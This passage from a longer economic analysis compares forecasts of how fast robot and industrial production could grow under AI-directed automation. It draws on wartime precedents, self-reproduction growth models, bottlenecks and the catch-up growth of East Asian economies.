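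Willow Run's actual record supports both sides of this argument. The plant started so slowly that beating its schedule would not require a superintelligence, and better engineering might have avoided some of the delay. But Willow Run was a new factory, so its record is stronger evidence of how long it takes to build and equip a factory than of how long it takes to convert existing car plants, which is how the *AI 2027* expansion begins.

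Lee uses peacetime precedents and reaches a much slower forecast. In his debate with Cotra, he points to Waymo, whose self-driving cars already work but will take years to spread until most taxis are driverless, because building factories and winning regulatory approval take time. He expects humanoid robots to follow a similar path, so he allows 10 to 20 years for them to spread. He thus treats the pace of ordinary product launches as an approximate upper limit. Waymo is a reasonable precedent for a company with a useful product and cautious regulators, but a poor one for the economic zones in *AI 2027*, where governments have waived most of the rules.

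### Multiplying today's trend

Denain and Rivière rely least on guesswork. They use six cases to estimate how much a sudden increase in demand speeds up an industry's growth compared with its earlier trend, then apply that acceleration to robots. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Case | Annual multiplier before | Annual multiplier after | Acceleration (after ÷ before) | Quadruped doubling time with the same acceleration |
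|---|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 | 3.5 months |
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6.0 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 6.1 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 6.9 months |
| Small attack drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 8.3 months |

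Their headline range, an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2 times, covers the four cases in the middle of the table, which they consider the most comparable. Synthetic rubber is far above that range. The American industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with huge government spending. Drones are below the range, although their production rose from small workshops to more than two million a year. The figure for drones may be low because it covers the whole world, including makers whose output the war barely affected.

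Quadrupeds show how the calculation works. Their production has been doubling every 10 months, which is an annual multiplier of 2^(12/10) = 2.30. The two ends of the headline range then give:

2.30 × 1.4 = 3.22, a doubling time of 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3.22 = 7.1 months

2.30 × 2.2 = 5.06, a doubling time of 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 5.06 = 5.1 months

Denain and Rivière give 5 to 8 months, so the slow end of their range is slightly more cautious than the arithmetic. In the two outlying cases, quadrupeds would double every 8.3 months with the drone acceleration and every 3.5 months with the rubber acceleration. Doubling every 3.5 months multiplies output by 10.7 in a year, so tenfold annual growth is possible under this method, but only if the most extreme acceleration is applied to a product that is already growing quickly.

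The method assumes that a shock multiplies whatever growth came before it, but there is little evidence for this. Five of the six industries had been growing by less than a third each year before the shock. Only American tanks had a multiplier close to that of quadrupeds today. The tanks' acceleration implies a quadruped doubling time of 6 months, near the middle of the forecast, but that is just one case. Perhaps a shock brings industries up to a similar maximum growth rate, whatever their earlier trend. Quadrupeds would then grow about as fast as the fighters did, by a factor of 2.8 a year, and double every 8 months, only slightly faster than they do now. A forecaster could also measure acceleration by the change in doubling time. The fighters' doubling time fell from 37 months to 8, a factor of 4.6, and the same change would cut the quadrupeds' doubling time to about 2 months. The same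 fighter data can therefore support forecasts of 2, 5 or 8 months.

Denain and Rivière convert these rates into numbers of robots by imagining a demand shock at the end of 2027. They assume that humanoid production will by then have slowed from doubling every 6 months to every 9, because the present pace comes from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. Three years after the shock, the world would be making 10 to 30 million humanoids and 15 to 60 million quadrupeds a year.

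Much of the increase in humanoid production would happen without a shock. If production doubled every 9 months, it would grow 16-fold in three years, and the shock would multiply that by between 2.7 and 11. If production were doubling only every two years when the shock came, the same calculation would give 1.6 to 6 million humanoids a year. If the present trend continued without a shock, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, though Denain and Rivière consider that extrapolation much more speculative. The choice of trend therefore affects the forecast at least as much as the historical cases do.

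They start from the historical precedents, then revise their forecast mostly downwards to allow for the time needed to build factories and for shortages of precision parts. They think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million is plausible, but more than 15 million would need things to go unusually well. For quadrupeds, their central estimate of 8 to 15 million a year only just reaches the bottom of the range from the historical cases.

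Denain and Rivière assume human managers and mostly leave out robots that build other robots, so their numbers are not a forecast for AI-directed industry. Anyone who applies those numbers to a world with superintelligence has to add their own estimate of the speed-up.

### What each forecast depends on

| Forecast | How it uses the precedent | Adjustment for AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, interviewed by Patel | Floor for converting car plants | Faster, by an unstated amount | A billion robots a year, then doublings in under a year |
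| Todd | Starting point | None in the main estimate; 2 to 10 times faster with superintelligence | A billion robots a year in under 5 years |
| Reply to Todd | Starting point, then a floor once sped up | About 5 times faster | A billion robots a year within about a year |
| *AI 2027* | Starting point | Faster, by an unstated amount | A million robots a month by the end of 2028 |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | Starting point | 3 times faster, which he doubts | A wartime-style conversion in one year |
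| Denain and Rivière | Starting point, multiplying a trend by 1.4 to 2.2 | None | 10 to 30 million humanoids a year, three years after a shock |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | Approximate ceiling, from peacetime products | None stated | 100 million to a billion robots, 10 to 20 years after a prototype |

Multiplying a baseline trend is the method with the best evidence behind it, because both the trend and the accelerations come from production data. The result depends mostly on which trend the forecaster chooses and on the assumption that shocks multiply growth. The trend is fairly reliable for quadruped robots, which have an established market, but for humanoids it is a matter of judgement.

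Copying an absolute growth rate is simpler, but the forecast then depends on which case is copied. Reaching a billion robots a year takes 44 years at 30 per cent growth and 11 years at the fighters' rate. The historical rates are well measured, but applying a wartime aircraft industry's rate to a robot industry lacks support, because the two differ in starting size, parts and customer.

Forecasts that scale historical growth by a guessed AI speed-up produce the most dramatic results, but they have the weakest evidence. The guesses range from 2 to 10, and none of the forecasters bases a figure on measurements of how AI affects the speed of factories or construction projects. Todd's range alone would shorten 17 years of annual doublings to anywhere from under 2 years to more than 8.

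This guess also accounts for much of the gap between the forecasts. In *AI 2027*, robot production reaches 12 million a year about one year after superintelligence arrives. Denain and Rivière used the historical cases to estimate production of 10 to 30 million humanoids a year about three years after a demand shock, under human managers. The production rates are similar, but the times differ by the same factor of three that Alexander doubts. Someone who accepted that factor could consistently accept both forecasts.

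The faster forecasts are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Todd said his estimate contained little new to people who had followed Shulman. Forethought cites Todd, and *AI 2027* endorses Forethought's treatment. Alexander also refers readers to Todd. Binder's calculation is a better test of these forecasts' conclusions because it uses neither a wartime growth rate nor a guess about how much AI would increase such a rate.

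## What growth rate follows from how factories and machines are made?

A forecast of industrial growth can start from how quickly factories and machines can produce more of themselves, rather than from history. Suppose a group of factories, mines and power stations worth $100 million can produce $50 million of new ones a year, on top of replacing whatever wears out. If the owners reinvest everything, the group can grow by about half each year, regardless of how fast American industry grew in 1942. An economy's self-reproduction rate is the fastest its capital can grow if all output goes into more capital. Economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate, after John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out how to calculate it. No economy gets near this rate while people do the work, but if machines did it all, the rate would be a direct estimate of how fast industry could expand.

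### Two quick estimates

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made two such estimates for Forethought in May 2025. In both, they assumed today's machines with plentiful AI to control them, and estimated a doubling time of about a year.

One estimate compares the capital manufacturers own with what they produce. In 2022, American manufacturers held about $5.4 trillion of physical capital and produced about $2.6 trillion of value added. At that rate they would need 2.1 years to produce as much as they own. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but Davidson and Hadshar treat this as a small correction because very ambitious ones take less. The ratio also leaves out the cost of labour, which is very roughly half the cost of making capital goods. They expect robots to be cheaper than people, and round-the-clock operation to more than offset the remaining labour cost. They guess that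 superhuman management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4, to between six months and a year.

The ratio is a crude measure. Manufacturers' value added includes bread and medicines as well as machine tools, and the ratio omits the capital of the mines, power stations and builders needed to make new factories. For both reasons, it understates the doubling time. However, new machines start producing before the two years are up, so continuous reinvestment at the same rate would double the capital in about 17 months, ignoring wear.

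The other estimate asks how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, as well as the best people do, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. As in Shulman's similar calculation, yearly doublings would make the factories' share of that cost about ten times higher, and building new plants within weeks would be very expensive, if it were possible at all. Davidson and Hadshar think these added costs become tolerable at a doubling time of about two years, so they estimate one to two years. They then allow for a further halving if AI replaces the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's cost.

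They put less weight on the robot calculation, and the agreement between the two is weak evidence because each reaches a doubling time of a year only after adjustments by round factors of 2 or more that nobody has measured. Their appendix is also more cautious than their main text. It puts the first doublings at "a few years", partly because output of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years. A reader of Forethought's report raised the further problem that a solar-powered factory also needs panels, and each panel takes time to return the energy used to make it.

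### From purchases to a growth rate

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder's 2026 series, replaces the single ratio with data on the whole American economy, including power stations. The data come from input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder, the projection was within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. The latest detailed tables are for 2017.

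For each of 398 industries, Binder works out three quantities per dollar of annual output:

- A, the goods and services it uses up, such as the steel and electricity that go into a car
- B, the buildings and equipment it has to own
- D, the part of those buildings and equipment that it has to replace each year

He also counts roads, water systems and public power stations, which private accounts omit. Including them raises total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

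An economy with only one good shows how the calculation works. Suppose each dollar of annual output uses up 40 cents of the good and requires a dollar of capital, of which 10 cents wears out in a year. The remaining 50 cents can become new capital, so with g as the growth rate:

1 = 0.40 + 0.10 + g × 1.00, which gives g = 0.50

With 398 industries, the same balance has to hold for every good at once. If x is the list of all the industries' outputs:

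x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Only one mix of outputs lets every industry grow at the same rate with nothing left over, and that rate is the fastest the economy can sustain. Finding that mix and its growth rate is an eigenvalue problem, which a computer solves easily.

These are continuous growth rates, so they must be converted before they can be compared with historical multipliers. For a rate of g per year, the annual multiplier is e^g and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ g years. At a rate of 0.50, output multiplies by 1.65 each year and doubles every 17 months.

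If labour cost nothing and American plants kept their present hours, the rate would be 0.61, a doubling every 14 months. Longer hours raise the rate because the same machines make more. In Binder's "emergency" benchmark, every plant runs 24 hours a day, seven days a week, as in a wartime mobilisation, and stops only for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The rate is then 0.85, a doubling every 10 months. If machines never stopped, the rate would be 1.38, a doubling every six months, but no real factory could do that.

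The emergency benchmark measures how much more the existing machines could make, using a Census Bureau survey of manufacturers' capacity. Despite its name, it doesn't include a growth rate from any war. Few plants ever run at emergency capacity, so the survey answers depend heavily on managers' judgement. Binder expects a robot economy to do somewhat better than the benchmark, since robots could repair machines and change tools faster than human workers do.

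Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries, at their ordinary hours. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures look distorted, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. The United States is at the average. Binder could not find reliable data for China, but in the comments under *The AI Industrial Explosion* he guessed that China's rate would be somewhat higher because its industry uses more labour and less machinery.

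### Robots, ore and oil

Labour would not be free, because industry would have to build the robots and computers. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that a server, including its share of a data centre, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers. Including these costs lowers the growth rate at emergency hours only from 0.85 to 0.79. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, construction accounts for about a fifth of output and machinery for 17 per cent, compared with 1 per cent today. Robots and data centres together account for less than 2 per cent.

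Making both the robots and the computing ten times as expensive cuts the growth rate to 0.46 per year, a doubling every 18 months. A tenfold increase is not extreme for computing, because Binder's figure comes from an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. Replying to readers as djbinder, he accepted that a thousandfold higher computing cost could slow growth considerably, though he expected costs to fall before long.

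Fast growth would also push miners towards poorer ores. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would take about that much again. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. Together these increases lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, and aluminium could replace much of the copper.

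Oil is a harder limit. Binder estimates that building an economy five times the present size with today's methods would take at least 2,500 billion barrels, and only about 1,500 billion remain. Natural gas and coal would last longer, but burning that much would severely damage the climate. If the economy ran on electricity instead, at the equipment costs projected for 2030, the growth rate would be 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed with a commenter that four hours is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, so 0.45 is too high for a solar-powered economy.

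### What waiting costs

Goods that are on their way to becoming a factory produce nothing. Binder's equation for this effect follows from a simple model. Suppose capital K produces new capital at a rate r, and the owners reinvest all of it, but it starts work only after a construction lag of τ years. The capital that comes into use today was therefore made by the smaller stock that existed τ years ago:

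dK/dt = r × K(t − τ)

If K grows exponentially at rate g, the stock τ years ago was smaller by a factor of exp(−gτ), and the equation becomes:

g = r × exp(−gτ)

With r = 0.8 and a lag of half a year, g is 0.59, so output doubles every 14 months, compared with every 10 months without the lag. If capital became two and a half times as productive, raising r to 2, g would rise only to 1.13, because the same lag reduces growth by a larger proportion when the economy grows faster.

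| Rate without lag (r) | g, lag of 3 months | g, lag of 6 months | g, lag of 1 year | g, lag of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3.83 | 2.65 | 1.75 | 1.10 |

This partly supports the ceiling claim. Better engineering and management mostly raise r, and at high growth rates, further increases in r add less and less to growth. With a two-year construction lag, making capital more than 12 times as productive would less than triple the growth rate. Growing much faster than that would require AI to shorten construction time.

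The lag in the equation is shorter than the construction time because builders add materials throughout the project. If a factory takes six months to build, the average piece of it is in place for about three months before the factory is finished. Tesla's Shanghai car plant took 168 days to build, though most factories take one to two years. Binder's main case has an average lag of six months for buildings, which corresponds to a construction time of about a year, and one month for equipment. Buildings and equipment each make up about half of the capital, so the overall lag is about 3.5 months. Higher mining and fuel costs have already reduced his growth rate to 0.70, and the lags reduce it to 0.59. The same lag would lower the solar economy's rate from 0.45 to about 0.40, a doubling every 21 months.

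### What people consume

The calculations so far assume that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Americans today consume about four-fifths of their output, and most of their investment only replaces worn-out capital. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, as would the supply of goods to people. His more technical summary uses a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consuming now against consuming more later. The last row of the table shows an illustrative result from that model.

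| At emergency hours, after including | Growth rate | Doubling time | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 2.3 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months | 2.2 |
| Higher mining and fuel costs | 0.70 | 12 months | 2.0 |
| Construction lags | 0.59 | 14 months | 1.8 |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months | 1.4 |

Binder calculates that a whole economy could grow nearly as fast as American military aircraft output did during the war, provided it consumed almost nothing.

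One commenter under *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked why anyone would want that, since production today ultimately serves people who want the product, and who would buy a car every other day. Another commenter answered that factories can supply other factories, and that rival states or companies could absorb any amount of output in an arms race. Binder also expects competition to keep reinvestment high. If two equal countries can each grow at a rate of 0.8 and one of them consumes half its output, the other will have more than twice the first's capacity after two years. But countries accept large disadvantages for other reasons, and the amount people choose to consume remains the least certain number in the table.

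### Starting from today's economy

The self-reproduction rate applies to an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries. Compared with that mix, the American economy has far too many shops, offices and houses and far too few machine-tool makers. Binder therefore modelled the transition to that mix, using a simpler set of 71 industries. In the model, a planner decides at each moment which industries to expand, while people consume at least as much as they do now.

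Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small. Energy is the slowest of the important industries, and Binder treats it as the best single measure of the economy's size. Even with every plant on emergency hours, no construction lags and all output reinvested, energy output takes 2.4 years to double. With a six-month construction lag and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Across the combinations of assumptions he finds most plausible, the first doubling takes four to five years. With a one-year lag and 30 per cent reinvested, it takes nearly seven.

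The closest historical comparisons are broad measures of industry and capital. An engineer's essay, *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, adds two examples from Asia. South Korea's capital stock grew by about 13.2 per cent a year at its fastest, and China's electricity output grew by 14.2 per cent a year from 2004 to 2007.

| What grew | Annual growth | Doubling time |
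|---|---|---|
| South Korean capital stock, at its peak | 13% | 5.6 years |
| US real GDP, 1939–44 | 14% | 5.3 years |
| Chinese electricity, 2004–07 | 14% | 5.2 years |
| US industrial production, 1939 to July 1943 | 17% | 4.3 years |
| Binder's model: energy, first doubling | 17% | 4.3 years |
| Binder's model: energy, second doubling | 35% | 2.3 years |
| Binder's model: ideal mix, with lags, before consumption | 80% | 1.2 years |

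For about the first four years, a fully automated American economy would grow roughly as fast as American industry did with human workers during the war. Both figures are so uncertain that the exact match is a coincidence, but wartime growth in total industry is still a reasonable guide to the first doubling. After that, once there are enough plants making machinery and metals, it becomes a serious underestimate.

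Converting existing plants, which Shulman, Todd and *AI 2027* rely on, speeds up growth very little in this model. Binder let the planner dismantle buildings and machines and reuse their parts elsewhere. This brought the first doubling of energy forward by a few months at most, because people still need most of what the existing capital produces, and much of the rest is housing. Postponing purchases of cars and other durable goods also made almost no difference, since they are under 2 per cent of consumption. Converted car plants could still make a great many robots, but they would do little to increase the supply of electricity.

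The model assumes that automation is complete from the start. Investors might hesitate for a year or two, and the first automated building sites might be slow. But companies will probably have invested heavily in machinery and power by the time full automation is possible, which would give the transition a head start.

### Better methods than those of 2017

American companies chose their 2017 production methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. In an automated economy, labour would be cheap and borrowing expensive. Binder expects considerably faster growth if methods adapt, with a central range of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. At that rate, the whole economy would grow as fast as the fastest wartime ramps in single products.

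He is most confident that automated firms could save by doing without offices, car parks and personnel departments. If AI also shortens construction, that saving is enough to give a rate of 0.88. He also considers bringing average plants closer to the best ones, using more robots and fewer specialised machines, and building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year, because for most of its life it is a negligible part of the economy. All these changes together give a rate of 1.3 to 1.4.

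The rest of the range depends on older production methods. Binder applied the free-labour calculation to American tables going back to 1947 and found that the rate has more than halved since then. Over those decades, companies replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the amount of capital needed to make each tonne of steel. Some of the older methods would be better if machines replaced the workers they require. Using the best method for each industry from a choice of five different years, on top of most of the other changes, raises the rate to between 1.7 and 1.8.

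The 1947 figure, twice the modern rate, implies that American capital of the 1940s could in principle have doubled in about seven months, given free labour and the ideal mix of industries. The value of manufacturing facilities grew by only 11 per cent a year between 1940 and 1944, because the workforce was limited, output went into weapons and consumer goods, and the mix of industries suited peacetime. If Binder's method is sound, wartime industry as a whole grew far more slowly than its machines would have allowed. This is evidence against the claim that the wartime ramps had reached a physical limit, but not against the claim that an economy needs years to change its mix of industries.

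The range of four to eight months is much less certain than the basic doubling time of about a year. Binder had the AI model Claude estimate how much cheaper each type of equipment could become, and no measurements support those estimates. He also uses economists' estimates of how readily firms switch between workers and machines, which are based on small changes in wages, and applies them to a fall in labour costs of more than 90 per cent. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to those in the older tables to compare.

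In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder replaces fossil fuels with electricity from today's solar panels, and the growth rate falls from 1.15 to 0.48, a doubling every 17 months. An electricity industry that relies on these panels needs about 1.6 years to replace its own capital, which supports the objection about energy that a reader raised with Forethought. Binder thinks that light panels designed to last one year could return their energy in days or weeks, but they would need solar cells that no company yet makes at scale. Without such panels, the range of four to eight months requires continuing to burn fossil fuels.

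### How far to trust the calculation

All of these rates assume full automation, at least in mining, manufacturing, construction and energy. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that this automation won't happen. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, replied that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder's figures can't settle that question because they assume automation.

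The forecast growth rate is also higher because the model assumes a planner who knows in advance what every industry will need and never builds the wrong plant. Real investors make that mistake, and so did the wartime government, which paid for a factory that delivered two aircraft. Some of the faster cases assume that permits and inspections take no time. Binder grants that regulation will slow construction but doubts that it could stop an industrial explosion, since some state or country would allow the robots and grow rich. That argument is about whether the explosion would eventually happen, so it doesn't support the model's short construction times.

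The basic estimate uses 2017 methods, which makes it too low if technology improves. The capital data may make it too high. They value equipment after depreciation, so a half-depreciated press counts at half its price even if it still stamps as many panels as a new one. A fast-growing economy would have to pay full price for nearly all its presses. The tables therefore probably understate the capital it needs, although some of the recorded depreciation reflects obsolescence, which would not occur if technology did not change.

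### Weak links

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* disputes an assumption behind many of these forecasts. Davidson, in his earlier work, and the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in a review of the arguments, projected explosive growth (at least 30 per cent a year) using what economists call AK models. In an ordinary growth model, adding machines without adding workers brings diminishing returns. If output rises with the cube root of capital, ten times as many machines produce only 2.2 times as much. In an AK model they produce ten times as much, so growth can continue through investment alone.

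Binder's economy has the same property, but he gets it by letting the economy manufacture its own workers. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, gives the usual justification, that doubling every input should double output because a firm could set up an identical copy of what it already has. The assumption fails if some input can't be copied. Possible examples are ore, land and any task that still requires a person.

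Economists call such tasks weak links, because a product is only as good as its worst essential step. Chad Jones of Stanford, who has developed the argument with Christopher Tonetti, asked in Hoover Institution's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* whether bottlenecks sharply limit the prospects for faster growth over the next two decades. A simple formula shows how they could. Let s be the share of tasks that need people, h the amount of human work and m the amount of machine work, with both starting at 1:

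output = 1 ÷ (s/h + (1 − s)/m)

If people are needed for one task in 20 and machine work grows without limit while human work stays the same, output never exceeds 20 times its starting level. If they are needed for one task in four, the limit is four times. The formula assumes that more machine work can partly make up for missing human work. If it can't, output does not grow at all until more people take up the human tasks.

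Binder replies that they would. Automation frees workers from 19 tasks out of 20, so they can all move to the remaining one, and output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. This holds even under the stricter assumption. Twenty-fold growth is 4.3 doublings, which would take nine or ten years at the pace of his transition model, and he expects AI to have taken over the last tasks by then. If one task in four needed people, labour would run short after two doublings, in less than seven years.

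The reply works if displaced workers can do the remaining jobs. Packing boxes needs little training, but a clerk can't quickly become a technician who aligns optical equipment. The effect also depends on which tasks still need people. If people insist on human nurses and singers, those services will take up a growing share of spending and hold down measured GDP, while factories keep doubling. Binder accepts this and forecasts physical output instead of GDP, so much of his apparent disagreement with the economists is about which quantity to measure. If making machine tools or chips still required human work, that would limit both physical output and GDP.

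Chips are the most plausible bottleneck. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an essay by someone who spent more than three years putting AI into chip factories, estimates that general AI would raise the growth rate of chip output by only 20 to 30 per cent. For advanced chips, growth would rise from 14 per cent a year to between 17 and 18 per cent, which would double output about every four years. The author calls this estimate a guess, and it covers AI that helps existing factories, not an economy reorganised around growth.

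Binder, writing as djbinder, answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could afford to build many more chip factories and start them earlier. But an input can be hard to expand even if it is a small share of the cost. One commenter thought chips might well be the bottleneck by the fourth doubling, if not the first. Another suggested that only the most advanced chips, which require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, might be hard to scale up, and that older types would be much easier. Binder conceded that his transition model could miss a chip shortage because it groups chips with other products in a larger industry.

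## Were the fast growers only copying what others had already invented?

South Korean output per head doubled about every ten years between 1966 and 1990. American income per head grew by only 1.3 per cent a year between 1865 and 1914, according to figures Tooze quotes. At that rate, doubling takes more than 50 years. The United States was becoming the leading industrial power in those decades, and much of the technology it needed did not exist yet. Korea could buy machines that already worked, hire foreign engineers who knew how to run them, and sell the products in markets that other countries had developed.

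Korea, Japan and China are used as precedents for AI-directed industry, but an AI-directed economy in the United States would start at the frontier, with no richer country to copy. If copying explains those countries' high growth rates, judging a forecast for the frontier against those rates would make the forecast look too modest.

### The advantages of starting late

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron gave the classic account of catch-up growth in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1952). He argued that the further a country had fallen behind, the more technology it could borrow and the more suddenly its industry would grow. Latecomers such as Germany and Russia went straight to large modern plants, with money raised by big banks or the state. He also noticed that reliable factory workers were scarce in backward countries, which pushed industrialists there towards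 the newest labour-saving machines.

Later economists measured the effect. The University of Illinois' *Rich Country, Poor Country* (2009) describes work by Stephen Parente, who studied the subject with Edward Prescott. Parente found that early starters such as England, Australia and the United States took much longer than late starters to double their income per head from $2,000 to $4,000. Robert Lucas put the same idea into an equation in *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century* (2000):

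growth per head = 2% + 2.5% × ln (leader's income ÷ own income)

In Lucas's equation, a country with a tenth of the leader's income grows at 7.8 per cent a year and doubles its income in about nine years. At half the leader's income it grows at 3.7 per cent, and once it catches up it grows at the leader's 2 per cent. Lucas chose the numbers to match the broad historical pattern, so the equation illustrates the catch-up argument more than it tests it. But it shows how wrong a forecast could be if it applied Korea's growth rate to a country that is already rich.

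China borrowed foreign technology on a very large scale. In the 1950s, Soviet and East European allies helped it carry out what Brandt, Ma and Rawski (2016), in *Industrialization in China*, call the largest technology transfer in history up to that time. After 1978 it relied more on foreign investment, imported equipment and contact with foreign buyers. Foreign demand mattered less for China than for its smaller neighbours, because China has typically sold at least 85 per cent of its industrial output at home.

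### Does catching up happen by itself?

In *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing*, Rodrik (2013) found that factories in poor countries catch up whatever their countries' policies, as would be expected if borrowing were easy. Across 118 countries, output per worker in manufacturing closed its gap with the frontier by about 2.9 per cent a year. An industry with a quarter of the frontier's productivity would therefore raise its productivity about 4 percentage points a year faster than the leader (2.9 × ln 4). In an earlier version, Rodrik put the gain at 4.1 to 7.8 points.

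A 2026 paper by Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, also called *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing*, found no such tendency in 68 countries between 1990 and 2018. They attribute Rodrik's result to his data, which come from surveys that leave out many small or unregistered firms. In more than 40 per cent of the 30 mostly poorer countries they checked, the surveys covered less than half of manufacturing workers. Coverage also changed over time, and productivity appeared to grow fastest where coverage had shrunk. When they dropped the countries with the largest falls in coverage, the evidence for convergence in Rodrik's source disappeared too.

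Rodrik limited his conclusion to formal manufacturing, but Herrendorf and colleagues reply that formal firms in poor countries employ many informal workers and probably don't report them. Herrendorf and colleagues also have data better suited to the question. They find that, even for whole economies, a country with a tenth of frontier productivity in 1990 would typically have reached only about 16 per cent by 2018.

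Catching up can be much faster where there are fewer barriers, as between the American South and North, which shared a currency, a language and a national market. *A Long-Run Perspective on Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* (Klein, León-Ledesma and Crafts, 2025) estimates convergence rates of 6.3 to 8.3 per cent a year within the United States between 1958 and 2007, as Southern industry caught up with the North. At 7 per cent, half of the gap closes in ten years.

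Being behind therefore made fast growth possible for Korea and China, but most countries that were equally far behind grew slowly, so something else set the fast growers apart.

### More workers and more machines

In *The Tyranny of Numbers*, Young (1994) worked out how much of East Asia's growth came from using more labour and capital. The rest is growth in total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined.

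Taiwan shows how the method works. Outside agriculture, labour input grew by 5.1 per cent a year, including the effect of better education, and labour earned 71 per cent of income. Capital input grew by 12.3 per cent a year and earned the other 29 per cent. Weighting each by its share of income gives:

0.71 × 5.1 + 0.29 × 12.3 = 7.2 per cent a year

Output grew by 9.1 per cent, which leaves 1.9 per cent for productivity.

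| Economy | Output growth, % a year | From labour and capital | From productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 8.5 | 8.8 | −0.3 |
| South Korea, 1966–90, excluding agriculture | 10.4 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan, 1966–90, excluding agriculture | 9.1 | 7.2 | 1.9 |

American productivity grew by 1.4 per cent a year between 1947 and 1973, so three of these economies did only slightly better than a country at the frontier, and Singapore did worse. But Japan's productivity grew by 4.1 per cent a year between 1952 and 1973, which fits the usual picture of a country learning to use its workers and machines as well as the leader does.

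The others could have borrowed a great deal of technology even though their measured productivity grew slowly. When a Korean company bought a modern Japanese loom, Young's method counted the loom as capital rather than as productivity growth, although someone else's invention made it worth buying. Young's figures do show that these economies needed enormous amounts of investment and labour to use what they borrowed.

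In *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), Krugman was pessimistic about Singapore's future growth. The country had raised the employed share of its population from 27 to 51 per cent and investment from 11 to more than 40 per cent of output, and it could not repeat either increase. He compared it with the Soviet Union, which had also grown by moving people into factories and reinvesting its output, and had then slowed.

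Krugman's example shows why this kind of growth slows. Suppose each worker has $10,000 of equipment and produces $10,000 of goods a year, and the country invests a fifth of its output. Each worker gets another $2,000 of equipment, and if equipment earns 40 per cent a year, output rises by $800, or 8 per cent. But the number of workers is fixed, so each additional machine adds less output. By the time equipment per worker has doubled, the return might be 25 to 30 per cent and growth 5 to 6 per cent.

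### How long booms last

Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, looked for this slowdown in many countries' growth records. They found 28 episodes in which income per head grew by more than 6 per cent a year. The median episode lasted nine years, though their method excluded episodes shorter than eight years. Only two episodes, one in Korea and one in China, ended with growth speeding up. The median country's growth fell by 4.65 percentage points, to 2.1 per cent a year, which is close to the world average.

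A country's growth in one decade was also a poor guide to its growth in the next. Pritchett and Summers used this pattern to predict that Chinese income per head would grow by about 5 per cent a year between 2013 and 2023. Official figures show growth of a little under 6 per cent a year, far closer to their prediction than to the 9.7 per cent of the decade they started from.

The tendency of fast growth to slow is a serious reason to doubt forecasts that extend a few good years of industrial growth over decades. It is weaker evidence about an automated economy, because Pritchett and Summers don't identify its cause. They say they are much more confident that fast growth will slow than about why or when. If booms end because countries run out of new workers, automation could remove the cause, but if they end because of financial crises, bad policy or political upheaval, an automated economy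 might be just as vulnerable.

Nine years could also be long enough to matter. Binder expects electricity generation to double within about four years of general AI arriving, and again in another two. If growth did not slow after that, a third doubling would come by about the eighth year.

### Copying factories

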